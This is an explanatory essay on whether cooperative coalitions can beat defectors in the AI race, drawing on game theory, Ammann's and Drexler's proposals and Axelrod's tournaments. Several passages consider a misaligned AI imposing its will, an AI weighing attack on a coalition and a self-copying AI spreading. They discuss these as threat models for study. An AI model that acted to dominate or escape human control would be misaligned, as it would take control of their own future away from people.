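# Can a cooperative coalition defeat defectors in the AI race?

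## What the claim says and the game theory it needs

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The finish line is usually either artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains.

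Many researchers fear that racing developers will skimp on safety and lose control of what they build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that a country that stopped alone would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the think tank cited the head of Alibaba, who had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

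One reply is that some will refuse to cooperate, but if enough developers and states do cooperate, those who refuse will lose, give up or join. The cooperators form a coalition, a group of actors that has agreed on a rule, such as a limit on AI development, and acts together to uphold it. A defector breaks that rule, or refuses to accept it, because it expects to gain. Nora Ammann argues in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* that coordination can itself be a winning strategy. Eric Drexler, in *Coercive Cooperation*, proposes using strategic pressure to overcome the barriers to mutual benefit.

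A defector loses if the coalition outbuilds it, gives up if defecting does it more harm than good, and joins if it would benefit more as a member. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps predict when each outcome is likely.

### Cooperative AI as a research field

Much of the vocabulary comes from a field called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper distinguishes the field's "horizontal" problems, among several parties whose preferences all count, from the "vertical" problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what the person in charge of it intends. The distinction matters for the race because two perfectly aligned systems serving rival governments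 could still fight.

The field studies four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. It concentrates on mixed-motive situations, where interests partly overlap and partly conflict. One practical reason, given in the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Mixed Motive Settings*, is that commercial incentives are more likely to take care of settings where everyone wants the same thing.

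Dafoe and colleagues point out that once a third player enters a two-sided contest, at least one pair will typically have something to gain by cooperating, if only against the third, so pure conflict is rarer than it looks. A coalition against a defector is this kind of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues also list excluding and coercing outsiders among the field's possible downsides. Skill at cooperating therefore does not determine who benefits or guarantee that cooperators beat those who stay out.

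### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Most of the argument about the race relies on two small games. The tables below show them with the payoffs from Dafoe and colleagues. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
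|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **A hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

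An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect, while the stag hunt has two, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag is worth *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) on average and hunting the hare is worth 0, so A should hunt the stag if *p* is above about 55 per cent. Both players will cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will, and talking can give them that confidence. If A announces "stag" and B believes it, B's best reply is to hunt the stag too, which gives A a reason to do as it said.

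The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1.5*p* − 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5*p* for defecting. Defecting is better by half a point at every value of *p*, so A gains by cheating even if it trusts B completely. A conditional commitment does work. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Repeated play can also sustain cooperation, because each side can respond to a defection in later rounds.

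Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), call it a stag hunt, in which the stag includes avoiding shared mistakes such as an escalatory spiral. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call a superintelligence race a trust dilemma, another name for the same game. Abraham and colleagues put the prisoner's dilemma in their title, but their result depends on how the gains from being first compare with the perceived risks. Countries tend to accelerate when the gains are larger. When the risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, though cooperation becomes more stable.

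So the dispute is largely about how likely catastrophe is. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the risk at which pausing becomes better than building. Suppose a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, winning the race 1, losing it −1 and catastrophe −9. If the rival pauses, an actor that builds alone wins unless it loses control of its system. At a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, building is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which beats pausing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, building is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and pausing is better. The two options are equal at 10 per cent. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold falls to 1 per cent.

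In that model, both sides have the same estimate of the risk. Cooperation is harder when their estimates differ. An actor that puts the risk at 5 per cent will build whatever its rival does. The rival, which puts it at 20 per cent and would gladly have paused, now gets a payoff of −1.8 if it builds too and −2.6 if it doesn't, so it builds. One unconvinced actor is therefore enough to make a convinced one race, and reassurance doesn't help, because the convinced actor is right about what the other will do.

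The outcome can be different when one state is ahead. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, a state that pauses puts safety ahead of speed and may still come first if its lead is large. Depending on the lead and on how bad the players think a loss of control would be, both pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the laggard, which is less afraid, races to overtake it. The claim about coalitions has to hold in this fourth case.

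### Ways of defecting and ways of responding

"Defection" covers at least three kinds of conduct. A free rider benefits from the coalition without contributing to it or attacking it, like a developer that uses everyone else's published safety research but publishes none of its own. A racer ignores the limit in order to get ahead. An attacker tries to damage the coalition, for instance by sabotaging its data centres. Attacking can be a rational choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China in which cooperation yields the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

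The coalition can ignore a defector, exclude or punish it, or win it over. Ignoring a defector takes little effort, and it is often enough against a free rider, because the coalition loses only one contribution. Against a racer, it works only as long as the racer cannot catch up. To exclude or punish a defector, the coalition must control something the defector needs, such as advanced chips, and be able to verify compliance so that it notices the breach. Winning a defector over means offering it some benefit, but members that joined without one then learn that holding out is profitable.

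Attackers are harder to ignore. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a defender and an attacker whose efforts offset each other. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort divided by the value of what it stands to gain. Suppose a unit of effort costs either side 1, the system is worth 10 to the defender, and its failure is worth 5 to the attacker. The defender's ratio is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.2, so the attacker gives up. If failure is worth 20 to the attacker, its ratio drops to 0.05, and the defender has to put in as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps attacking. Even when the attacker gives up, the defender has to maintain just enough protection to keep it discouraged, so a coalition that sees no attacks may still be putting a lot of effort into defence.

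### Goods that one defector can spoil

How much a missing contribution matters depends on how contributions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer contrasted the ordinary case, in which they add up, with two others. Varian explains all three with the walls of a city. If the city relies on one wall, which is as strong as the builders' combined work makes it, safety depends on the total contribution. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will cross at its lowest point, safety is a weakest-link good, and the actor that contributes least sets the level for everyone. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety is a best-shot good, and the actor that contributes most sets the level.

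Suppose ten actors can each contribute one unit or nothing, and nine contribute. If the good depends on the total contribution, the group gets nine tenths of it. If it is a best-shot good, the group gets all of it, and one contributor would have been enough. If it is a weakest-link good, the group gets nothing.

The type of good also changes what the tenth actor wants to do. Suppose a contribution costs 4 and the full good is worth 10 to each actor.

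| Type of good | Supplied when nine of ten contribute | Tenth actor's payoff if it contributes | Tenth actor's payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | nine tenths | 6 | 9 |
| Best-shot | all | 6 | 10 |
| Weakest-link | none | 6 | 0 |

When the good depends on total contributions, the game is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. Each contributor gives up 4 and gets back only 1 from its own contribution, so everyone is tempted to hold back, even though all ten end with 6 if everyone contributes and 0 if no one does. The weakest-link good is a stag hunt. An actor that holds back ruins the good for itself too, so it has no reason to free ride on nine reliable partners. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on groups whose members moved in turn. Their experiments strongly confirmed its prediction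 that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

This is encouraging for coalitions only up to a point, because confidence in nine partners is much harder to come by than confidence in one. With the numbers above, contributing to the weakest-link good is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others contribute exceeds 40 per cent. If each of them is independently 90 per cent reliable, that chance is 0.9 to the ninth power, or 39 per cent, and a sensible actor doesn't contribute. At 95 per cent reliability, the chance is 63 per cent and the actor contributes. Seeing what others have done also helps. Varian shows that a weakest-link game settles on its best equilibrium when actors move one after another and can observe earlier moves. Verification does something similar for a treaty.

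The other limit is that these results concern free riders, whereas a racer is seeking a private prize. If breaking the rule wins the tenth actor a private prize worth 8, it will break the rule, because contributing would bring it only 6. The other nine will each have contributed 4 and received nothing in return.

AI safety involves goods of all three types. The benefit of funding safety research depends roughly on the total contributed. Discovering a safety technique is a best-shot good, since one developer can find it and publish it for the rest. A halt to superintelligence is close to a weakest-link good, because an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone, including its developer. Some goods are mixtures. One laboratory can discover a technique, but if a single unsafe system can do worldwide harm, every laboratory able to build one has to adopt the technique.

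A coalition can therefore ignore a defector when it is pooling money or looking for a technique, but not when it needs everyone to abstain from building a dangerous system. Even then, only actors able to build that system matter. A state without the necessary compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, can reject a halt without undermining it. Besides persuading a defector, the coalition can keep the defector's compute below the dangerous level or build defences good enough to protect everyone else if one actor fails.

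## The case for win-win coalitions of people and AI systems

A coalition that wants to persuade a racer, withhold compute from it or build defences against it has to agree on who does what and who pays. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (January 2026), which Ammann wrote with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5, describes how such an agreement might come about. Ammann argues that people and AI systems can form a coalition so productive and well defended that a would-be defector does better by joining it than by fighting it. Drexler reaches a similar conclusion from a table of payoffs for two rival powers. Both argue from incentives, without experiments or historical cases, so their conclusions depend on whether their assumptions hold.

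### Two failures to avoid

Ammann wants to avoid two failures. In unilateral domination, one actor pulls far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. That actor might be a misaligned AI system, a group of people using AI, or a tightly knit coalition. In competitive erosion, nobody wins outright, but competition wears away whatever doesn't help actors compete. Developers cut corners, and people hand one decision after another to AI systems because each step makes sense on its own, until nobody can control the overall direction.

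A coalition needs enough strength to restrain its rivals and avoid erosion, but if it is strong enough to beat every rival, it could itself become the dominator. As a safeguard, Ammann wants the coalition to make deals that are Pareto improvements, which leave at least one party better off and no party worse off. Punishing defectors would leave them worse off, so her coalition has to rely mainly on attracting them and surviving their attacks.

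Her plan also needs time, and she concedes that it may not help much if capabilities improve too fast for people to respond. She expects AI to improve quickly for at least a few more years, but without a sudden leap, and she expects several strong actors to remain. When she wrote, at least three companies were taking turns in the lead, and companies that publish their models for anyone to download kept catching up. She also assumes that current training methods can produce powerful systems that are "essentially aligned"; if they can't, the most dangerous defectors may be the coalition's own strongest members.

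### Making agreements cheaper

Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because the transaction costs, meaning the costs of arranging them, are too high. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if these costs were low enough. Ammann lists four abilities that coalition members need, and a transaction cost hinders each one.

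| What a member must do | Why it is costly | What might make it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the world | Someone has to find out what is true and what an agreement would change | Shared knowledge bases, prediction markets, sensor networks |
| Know its own interests | A company or nation has to settle which trade-offs it would accept | Tools for drawing out preferences and for group deliberation |
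| Bargain with others | Each side may misstate what it wants | AI negotiators, bargaining rules that give no advantage to lying |
| Trust that others will comply | Someone has to check on the parties and penalise breaches | Secure hardware, tamper-evident sensors, verifiable computation |

These costs can rise quickly as a coalition grows. Suppose ten developers could sign a safety agreement worth 3 to each of them, or 30 in all. If every pair has to negotiate and monitor each other at a cost of 1 per pair, the 45 pairs spend 45 in total and the agreement isn't worth having. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1 per pair, the total falls to 4.5, which leaves a gain of 25.5.

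Ammann takes the idea of AI negotiators partly from Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that negotiates all day according to its owner's preferences. A delivery lorry's agent would receive a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would pay the residents or take another route. The agents of ten thousand residents could almost instantly form a group to bargain with a polluting factory. In a programme thesis published by the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) also envisages agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

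The AI race lacks several things that this kind of bargaining needs, including agreed starting rights. In a noise dispute, for example, who pays whom depends on whether one party has a right to make noise or the other has a right to quiet. Similarly, if states have a right to build superintelligence, a state that wants a rival to stop must pay it, and if they have no such right, the rival must buy permission to build. Krier leaves such choices to existing law and democratic politics, but rival states have no common legislature to make them.

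A hold-out can also block cooperation by demanding an absurd price for consent. Krier would tax people on the price they claim, so someone who values a house at 10 million dollars to block a development would pay tax on 10 million. But nobody can levy that tax on a great power. Agreements are hard to enforce for the same reason. Krier acknowledges that a ruler cannot credibly promise not to abuse power later, because no outside authority enforces contracts with the ruler.

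One reply to Ammann borrows a solution from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which American and Chinese superintelligent systems jointly design a third system whose overriding aim is to enforce a treaty between them. The reply assumes that developers have already aligned superintelligence, but achieving that is a large part of what the treaty would be for. Differences in power between agents are a problem even within one country. A reader of Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat both the payment system and the regulators.

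Krier acknowledges that nobody can bargain with an actor who intends to release a pathogen, and that the state has to stop such people by law and force. Easier bargaining could help willing members form a far larger coalition than they could today, but it does much less about an actor that wants what the coalition exists to prevent.

### Making attack less attractive than membership

Ammann proposes that the coalition invest its gains in resilience, prosperity and assurance. Resilience means defences that make an attack less likely to succeed, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting epidemics early and writing provably secure software. Prosperity gives outsiders a reason to join. Assurance means technology that can verify, without exposing members' secrets, that they are keeping their promises, which makes cheating and free riding harder. She expects the gains from each round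 of investment to pay for the next.

Outsiders can free ride on much of the resilience the coalition builds, such as early warning of an epidemic, so resilience gives them little reason to join. To attract them, the coalition needs club goods, which are benefits it can reserve for members, such as favourable trade or access to shared capabilities.

Suppose resilience adds 4 to every actor's payoff, club goods add another 6 for members, and membership subtracts 3. An outsider gets 4 by staying out and 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 by joining. It can also attack, which subtracts 5 and adds 50 if it succeeds. At a 40 per cent chance of success, attacking has an expected payoff of 20 − 5 = 15, so the outsider attacks. If better defences cut that chance to 20 per cent, the expected payoff falls to 5 and the outsider joins. Joining is better than attacking whenever the chance of success is below 24 per cent.

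An actor certain of victory would get 45 by attacking, and the coalition could win it over only by raising the value of its club goods from 6 to more than 44. Ammann accepts this limit and writes that her coalition would fail if an actor had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. She thinks such a lead would be very hard to get in a world with secure computers and well-informed people.

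Short of that, she sees several reasons for AI systems more powerful than any person to join. They would gain from trade and from capabilities that no single actor has. Attacking a resilient coalition would use up resources and might fail. The universe holds so much matter and energy that fighting over Earth could take more resources than expanding elsewhere. An AI system that builds a stronger successor also faces an alignment problem, because the successor may not share its goals. The original system may therefore prefer to improve through better tools and cooperation. Ammann adds considerations from the writer Beren Millidge, including that an advanced civilisation could keep humans around using almost none of its resources, and that caring for weaker agents might show other AI systems that a system is cooperative.

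As an AI system grows stronger relative to the coalition, it gains less from trade and loses less by attacking. The successor problem gives an AI system a reason to be careful about modifying itself, but the partners it turns to could all be other AI systems. A system that would give up little by being generous still needs a motive to be generous. Ammann says that alignment alone is not enough to bring powerful systems into the coalition. But her other reasons depend so much on the balance of strength that her argument relies on alignment more than her list suggests.

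Human members could also lose ground inside the coalition. Ammann points out that bargaining doesn't make shares fair. If Alice has 2 units and Bob has 1, and both holdings double every year, Bob is always one year behind, which Ammann thinks may be acceptable. One reply is that she leaves out the "intelligence curse", the worry that states and companies will stop investing in people once AI does their work. If Bob's holdings instead doubled only every second year, he would have 32 units after ten years and Alice would have 2,048.

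### Why seizing everything may not pay

Abundance matters more in Drexler's argument. In a 2018 talk and in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he asks how the temptation to grab resources changes when AI makes the total vastly larger. He treats every doubling of an actor's resources as equally valuable, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

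In this example, two actors each start with half of everything. When the total grows, they can split it equally, or one can seize 90 per cent. The table shows each actor's gain, measured in doublings of its starting amount.

| Growth of the total | Each actor's gain from an equal split | Gain from seizing 90 per cent | Change for the actor left with 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 50 per cent | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
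| Thousandfold | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7.6 |

The actor left with 10 per cent ends up poorer than it started after 50 per cent growth, but 200 times richer after thousandfold growth. Yet the extra gain from seizing 90 per cent is about 0.85 of a doubling in both rows, so the temptation to seize it seems just as strong. Drexler answers in a footnote that people judge gains from their present position, and would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a future fortune.

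That may well be true, but his conclusion holds without it if a failed grab means losing the new wealth. Suppose an actor can either accept a guaranteed equal split or try to seize 90 per cent, keeping only its starting wealth if it fails. With 50 per cent growth, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 41 per cent. With thousandfold growth, the chance must exceed 92 per cent, because the actor is risking ten doublings of its wealth to gain less than one more.

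Drexler concedes that some desires don't fit the model. Greater wealth for all can soften rivalry over status, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". This desire is a serious exception when the actors are great powers.

### Drexler's payoffs for two great powers

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), each of two powers can either cooperate by seeking a stable defence or seek domination by building superior offensive forces. Drexler gives these payoffs, with power A's first.

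| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The gap between 95 and 100 is small because of the argument from abundance. The question marks stand for a struggle whose result neither side can predict. Suppose A can either take a certain 95 or gamble on domination, which yields 100 with probability *q* and −100 otherwise. The gamble has an expected payoff of 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), or 200*q* − 100, which is more than 95 only if *q* exceeds 97.5 per cent.

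The threshold depends heavily on that small gap. Drexler admits that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. If cooperation were worth 50 instead of 95, a 75 per cent chance of winning would break even.

Even so, few states could honestly claim such odds. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, also from 2025, explains why. New algorithms keep reducing the compute that developers need, so a lead in chips may not last. Rivals may know far more than they reveal. In 2023 the United States discovered that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. New weapons have often behaved unexpectedly in war. Confidence would also be dangerous, because a rival that sees itself losing might strike first. Drexler gives the example of a high-altitude nuclear explosion,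 whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck data centres without directly harming people.

So far the gamble has been compared with a certain 95, but A can get 95 only if B cooperates. Suppose that if both seek domination, each has an even chance of winning, so the struggle is worth 0 on average. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A gets 0 by doing the same and −100 by cooperating. A does better by seeking domination in both cases, but both powers prefer 95 to 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With uneven odds, each power's incentives stay the same as long as its chance of winning the struggle is above 0 and below 97.5 per cent.

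Drexler writes that states with mutual confidence and informed, rational choice would cooperate. With these payoffs they wouldn't, because a state that is sure its rival will cooperate still gains 5 points by betraying it. But fear is a much stronger motive here than greed, since seeking domination gains A only 5 points against a cooperative rival and saves it 100 against a hostile one. Drexler's argument works if something removes the outcomes in which one side crushes the other.

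Drexler proposes defence that both sides can verify. He expects advanced AI to design and mass-produce defensive weapons, and to let each side check what the other's forces can do without either side exposing every secret. He builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states feel least threatened by each other's preparations when defence has the advantage and observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

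The defence doesn't have to be perfect. Drexler gives no figures for partial protection, but suppose a failed bid for domination leaves the attacker with 0 and the cooperator with 50, and the other payoffs stay the same, including 0 for mutual struggle.

| Chance that a bid against a cooperator succeeds | Attacker's average payoff | Cooperator's average payoff | Confidence in the rival needed to cooperate |
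|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 100 | −100 | No amount is enough |
| 90 per cent | 90 | −85 | 94 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 | −25 | 36 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 20 | 20 | None |

Once the chance of success falls below 95 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, and a state that trusts its rival enough should cooperate. Below one third, cooperating is better whatever the rival does. A low chance of success encourages cooperation only if both governments believe it is low, so the defence has to be verifiable as well as strong.

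### Pressing a rival to cooperate

A rival may fail to see that stable defence is possible, its military may be organised around winning, or it may fear a trick. Drexler proposes overcoming these obstacles with coercive cooperation, meaning pressure towards a shared benefit.

Drexler prefers warnings to threats, following Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, because the speaker would do so anyway. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike is a threat, and the listener may doubt it because carrying it out would do the speaker so much harm. A power pressing for cooperation can warn that an unrestrained race could destroy both sides. It can also warn that it will strengthen its own forces if the rival refuses to cooperate, since refusing a defence known to be feasible suggests hostile intent. Drexler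 would also give arms makers and military laboratories a large role in building the defences, so that they have less reason to resist.

A warning persuades only a rival that believes in the danger, and one that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent may take it for a ploy. Timing is also a problem. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler predicts that AI will first make software secure, then enable selective transparency, then expand manufacturing, and only then make it possible to deploy verifiable defences on an overwhelming scale. Until those defences exist, the two powers face something close to the original prisoner's dilemma, because they would have to hold back during the most dangerous part of the race while relying on a protection that neither yet has.

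### If attack is cheap, or the attacker multiplies

Ammann treats the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack, as an empirical question. Her best guess is that it favours defence, because abundance makes fighting a poor use of resources. That reason bears on whether anyone would want to attack, but doesn't show that an attack would be hard. She adds that if offence has the advantage, there may be little anyone can do, so people should act as if defence can win.

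A reader asked Ammann what she would do if she became convinced that offence was favoured. One reply drew on Drexler to argue that a coalition could still defend itself even if defence costs more than attack. If it takes 3 units of defence to cancel 1 unit of attack, a coalition facing 10 units of attack needs 30 units of defence, which a rich coalition can afford. Usually, the rival can't tell those 30 units from preparations for an attack, so it builds more weapons in response. If the coalition can prove that its forces are purely defensive, it can outspend the attacker without provoking a further build-up.

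Where attack takes so few resources that no defence is practical, the options in the same answer are mutual restraint, preventing the technology, or giving a central authority the power to keep people safe. A coalition could therefore still act in a world that favours offence, but these measures differ from what Ammann recommends, and a coalition that relied only on defence would have neglected them.

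Another reader attacked the argument from abundance. Algae grow into contested patches even when there is open water elsewhere. The prospect of missing opportunities elsewhere deters an actor that has to choose where to send limited forces, but an AI system that copies itself quickly could send copies everywhere. The open space also wouldn't last, because a population that keeps doubling fills a territory a thousand times larger in ten doublings.

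Only one of Ammann's reasons still applies to such a replicator, namely the losses it would suffer by attacking. If the coalition destroys the copies sent against it, a replicator that keeps attacking grows more slowly than one that stays away. This works only if the replicator loses more by attacking than it can seize, so the coalition has to keep its defences strong enough to ensure this for as long as the replicator keeps multiplying.

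## Tournaments and laboratory groups in which cooperators faced defectors

Ammann and Drexler reason about what sensible actors would do. Researchers have also tested cooperators against defectors, in tournaments between computer programs and in experiments where people played for money. Cooperators often did well, but mostly when they could respond to a defection.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma many times. Each program met every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, each program got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

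The first tournament had 14 entries. The winner was tit for tat, a program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit for tat won again.

In the second tournament the programs didn't know how long a match would last, which matters because a known last round can undermine cooperation. If both players know that round 200 is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 199 can then change what happens in round 200, so they defect in round 199 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

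Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It won on total points because it earned close to 3 points a round against other cooperative programs, while aggressive programs provoked retaliation and earned only 1 in many rounds. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it didn't try to beat its opponent, and it was simple enough for others to understand.

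The code that ran the second tournament is lost, but the programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got them working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program resembles tit for tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or very hostile.

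The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves on average, and many entrants, who knew the result of the first tournament, had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Most of the top programs had learned to play through automated training. They cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker programs. A program's rank therefore depends heavily on which other programs enter, and the tournaments are better evidence for reciprocity in general than for tit for tat.

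### How a few reciprocators can spread among defectors

A coalition may have to start among much less cooperative players than tit for tat did. In 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton examined whether reciprocity could take hold in a population where everyone else defects. They compared average scores and assumed that the strategy with the higher score spreads, a method some models of AI development also use.

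Suppose that after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, or 30 per match on average. A constant defector facing a tit-for-tat player earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are nine later rounds on average, so the defector's average total is 14. The table gives the average total for the player named on the left.

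| | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 10 |

A lone reciprocator fails because it earns 9 from each defector, while defectors earn 10 from one another. A cluster of reciprocators can succeed if its members, who earn 30 from each other, meet often enough. If a share *p* of their encounters is with fellow members, they average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + 21*p*. The defectors still average about 10 because most of them never meet the cluster, so the cluster does better once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

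A cluster of defectors can't do the same to a population of reciprocators. The reciprocators earn 30, while the defectors would earn 14 from the reciprocators and only 10 from one another, so clustering makes the defectors even worse off.

The cluster's advantage shrinks if matches are shorter. With a 0.7 chance of another round, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each, a tit-for-tat player earns 2.33 from a defector, and two defectors earn 3.33 each. If cluster members have a share *p* of their encounters with each other, they average 2.33 + 7.67*p*, which exceeds 3.33 only when *p* is above about 13 per cent.

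If the chance of another round is below two thirds, a population of tit-for-tat players is no longer stable. It can be invaded by a player that defects every other round, alternately earning 5 and 0. When the chance is 0.6, this player earns 7.8 on average, while steady cooperation earns 7.5. Constant defection earns only 6.5, so a population may resist players that always defect and still lose to players that defect only some of the time.

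These thresholds favour small coalitions, but they depend on a first betrayal doing little harm. With a 0.9 chance of another round, a reciprocator that meets a defector ends with 9 points instead of 10. If it lost 20 points in the first betrayal, as it might by losing ground in an arms race, it would end with −11, and members of the cluster would need to have 51 per cent of their encounters with each other. A coalition in that position would have to deal mostly with its own members or protect itself against the first betrayal.

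### Errors and unconditional cooperators

Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first answers that retaliation, and they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The second mistake can either restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, two such players would average about 2.5 points a round over 151 rounds, the average match length in Axelrod's second tournament, but they would lose very little over ten rounds.

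Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with this error rate. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have designed their programs to handle errors if they had known to expect them.

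One remedy is to forgive some defections. With the tournament payoffs, a player in a long match can forgive up to a third of them. If it forgives more, an opponent that defects in every other round earns more than one that always cooperates. A coalition monitoring AI developers would face a similar choice. An ambiguous sign of a forbidden training run may be a false alarm, but excusing every such sign invites cheating.

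Players that always cooperate weaken a population in a less visible way. Among tit-for-tat players, they also earn 30, so their numbers can drift upwards. Mistakes even give them an advantage, because they never prolong a run of retaliation. But a defector earns 50 in an average match against an unconditional cooperator, compared with 14 against a tit-for-tat player.

If unconditional cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, a newly arrived defector averages 50*x* + 14(1 − *x*), or 14 + 36*x*, while everyone else averages 30. Defectors therefore start to spread once *x* exceeds 44 per cent. A coalition that ignores defectors consists entirely of unconditional cooperators, so in this game defectors would spread through it. A coalition can still stop them if some of its members never retaliate, provided that enough of the others do.

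### Paying to punish free riders

In a group, a player using tit for tat can't single out the defector. If nine members contribute to a shared project and the tenth doesn't, a member who stops contributing in protest also hurts the other eight who cooperated. Experimenters have therefore given participants a separate way to penalise individuals.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily, even though punishing cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further free riders fell below the group's standard, the more others punished them.

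Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran an adapted version of Fehr and Gächter's design with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played anonymously in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each kept 20. If three contributed everything and one contributed nothing, the free rider ended with 44 and the others with 24.

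The groups played ten rounds in which members could only contribute and ten in which they could also punish. In the punishment rounds, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten penalty points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
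|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
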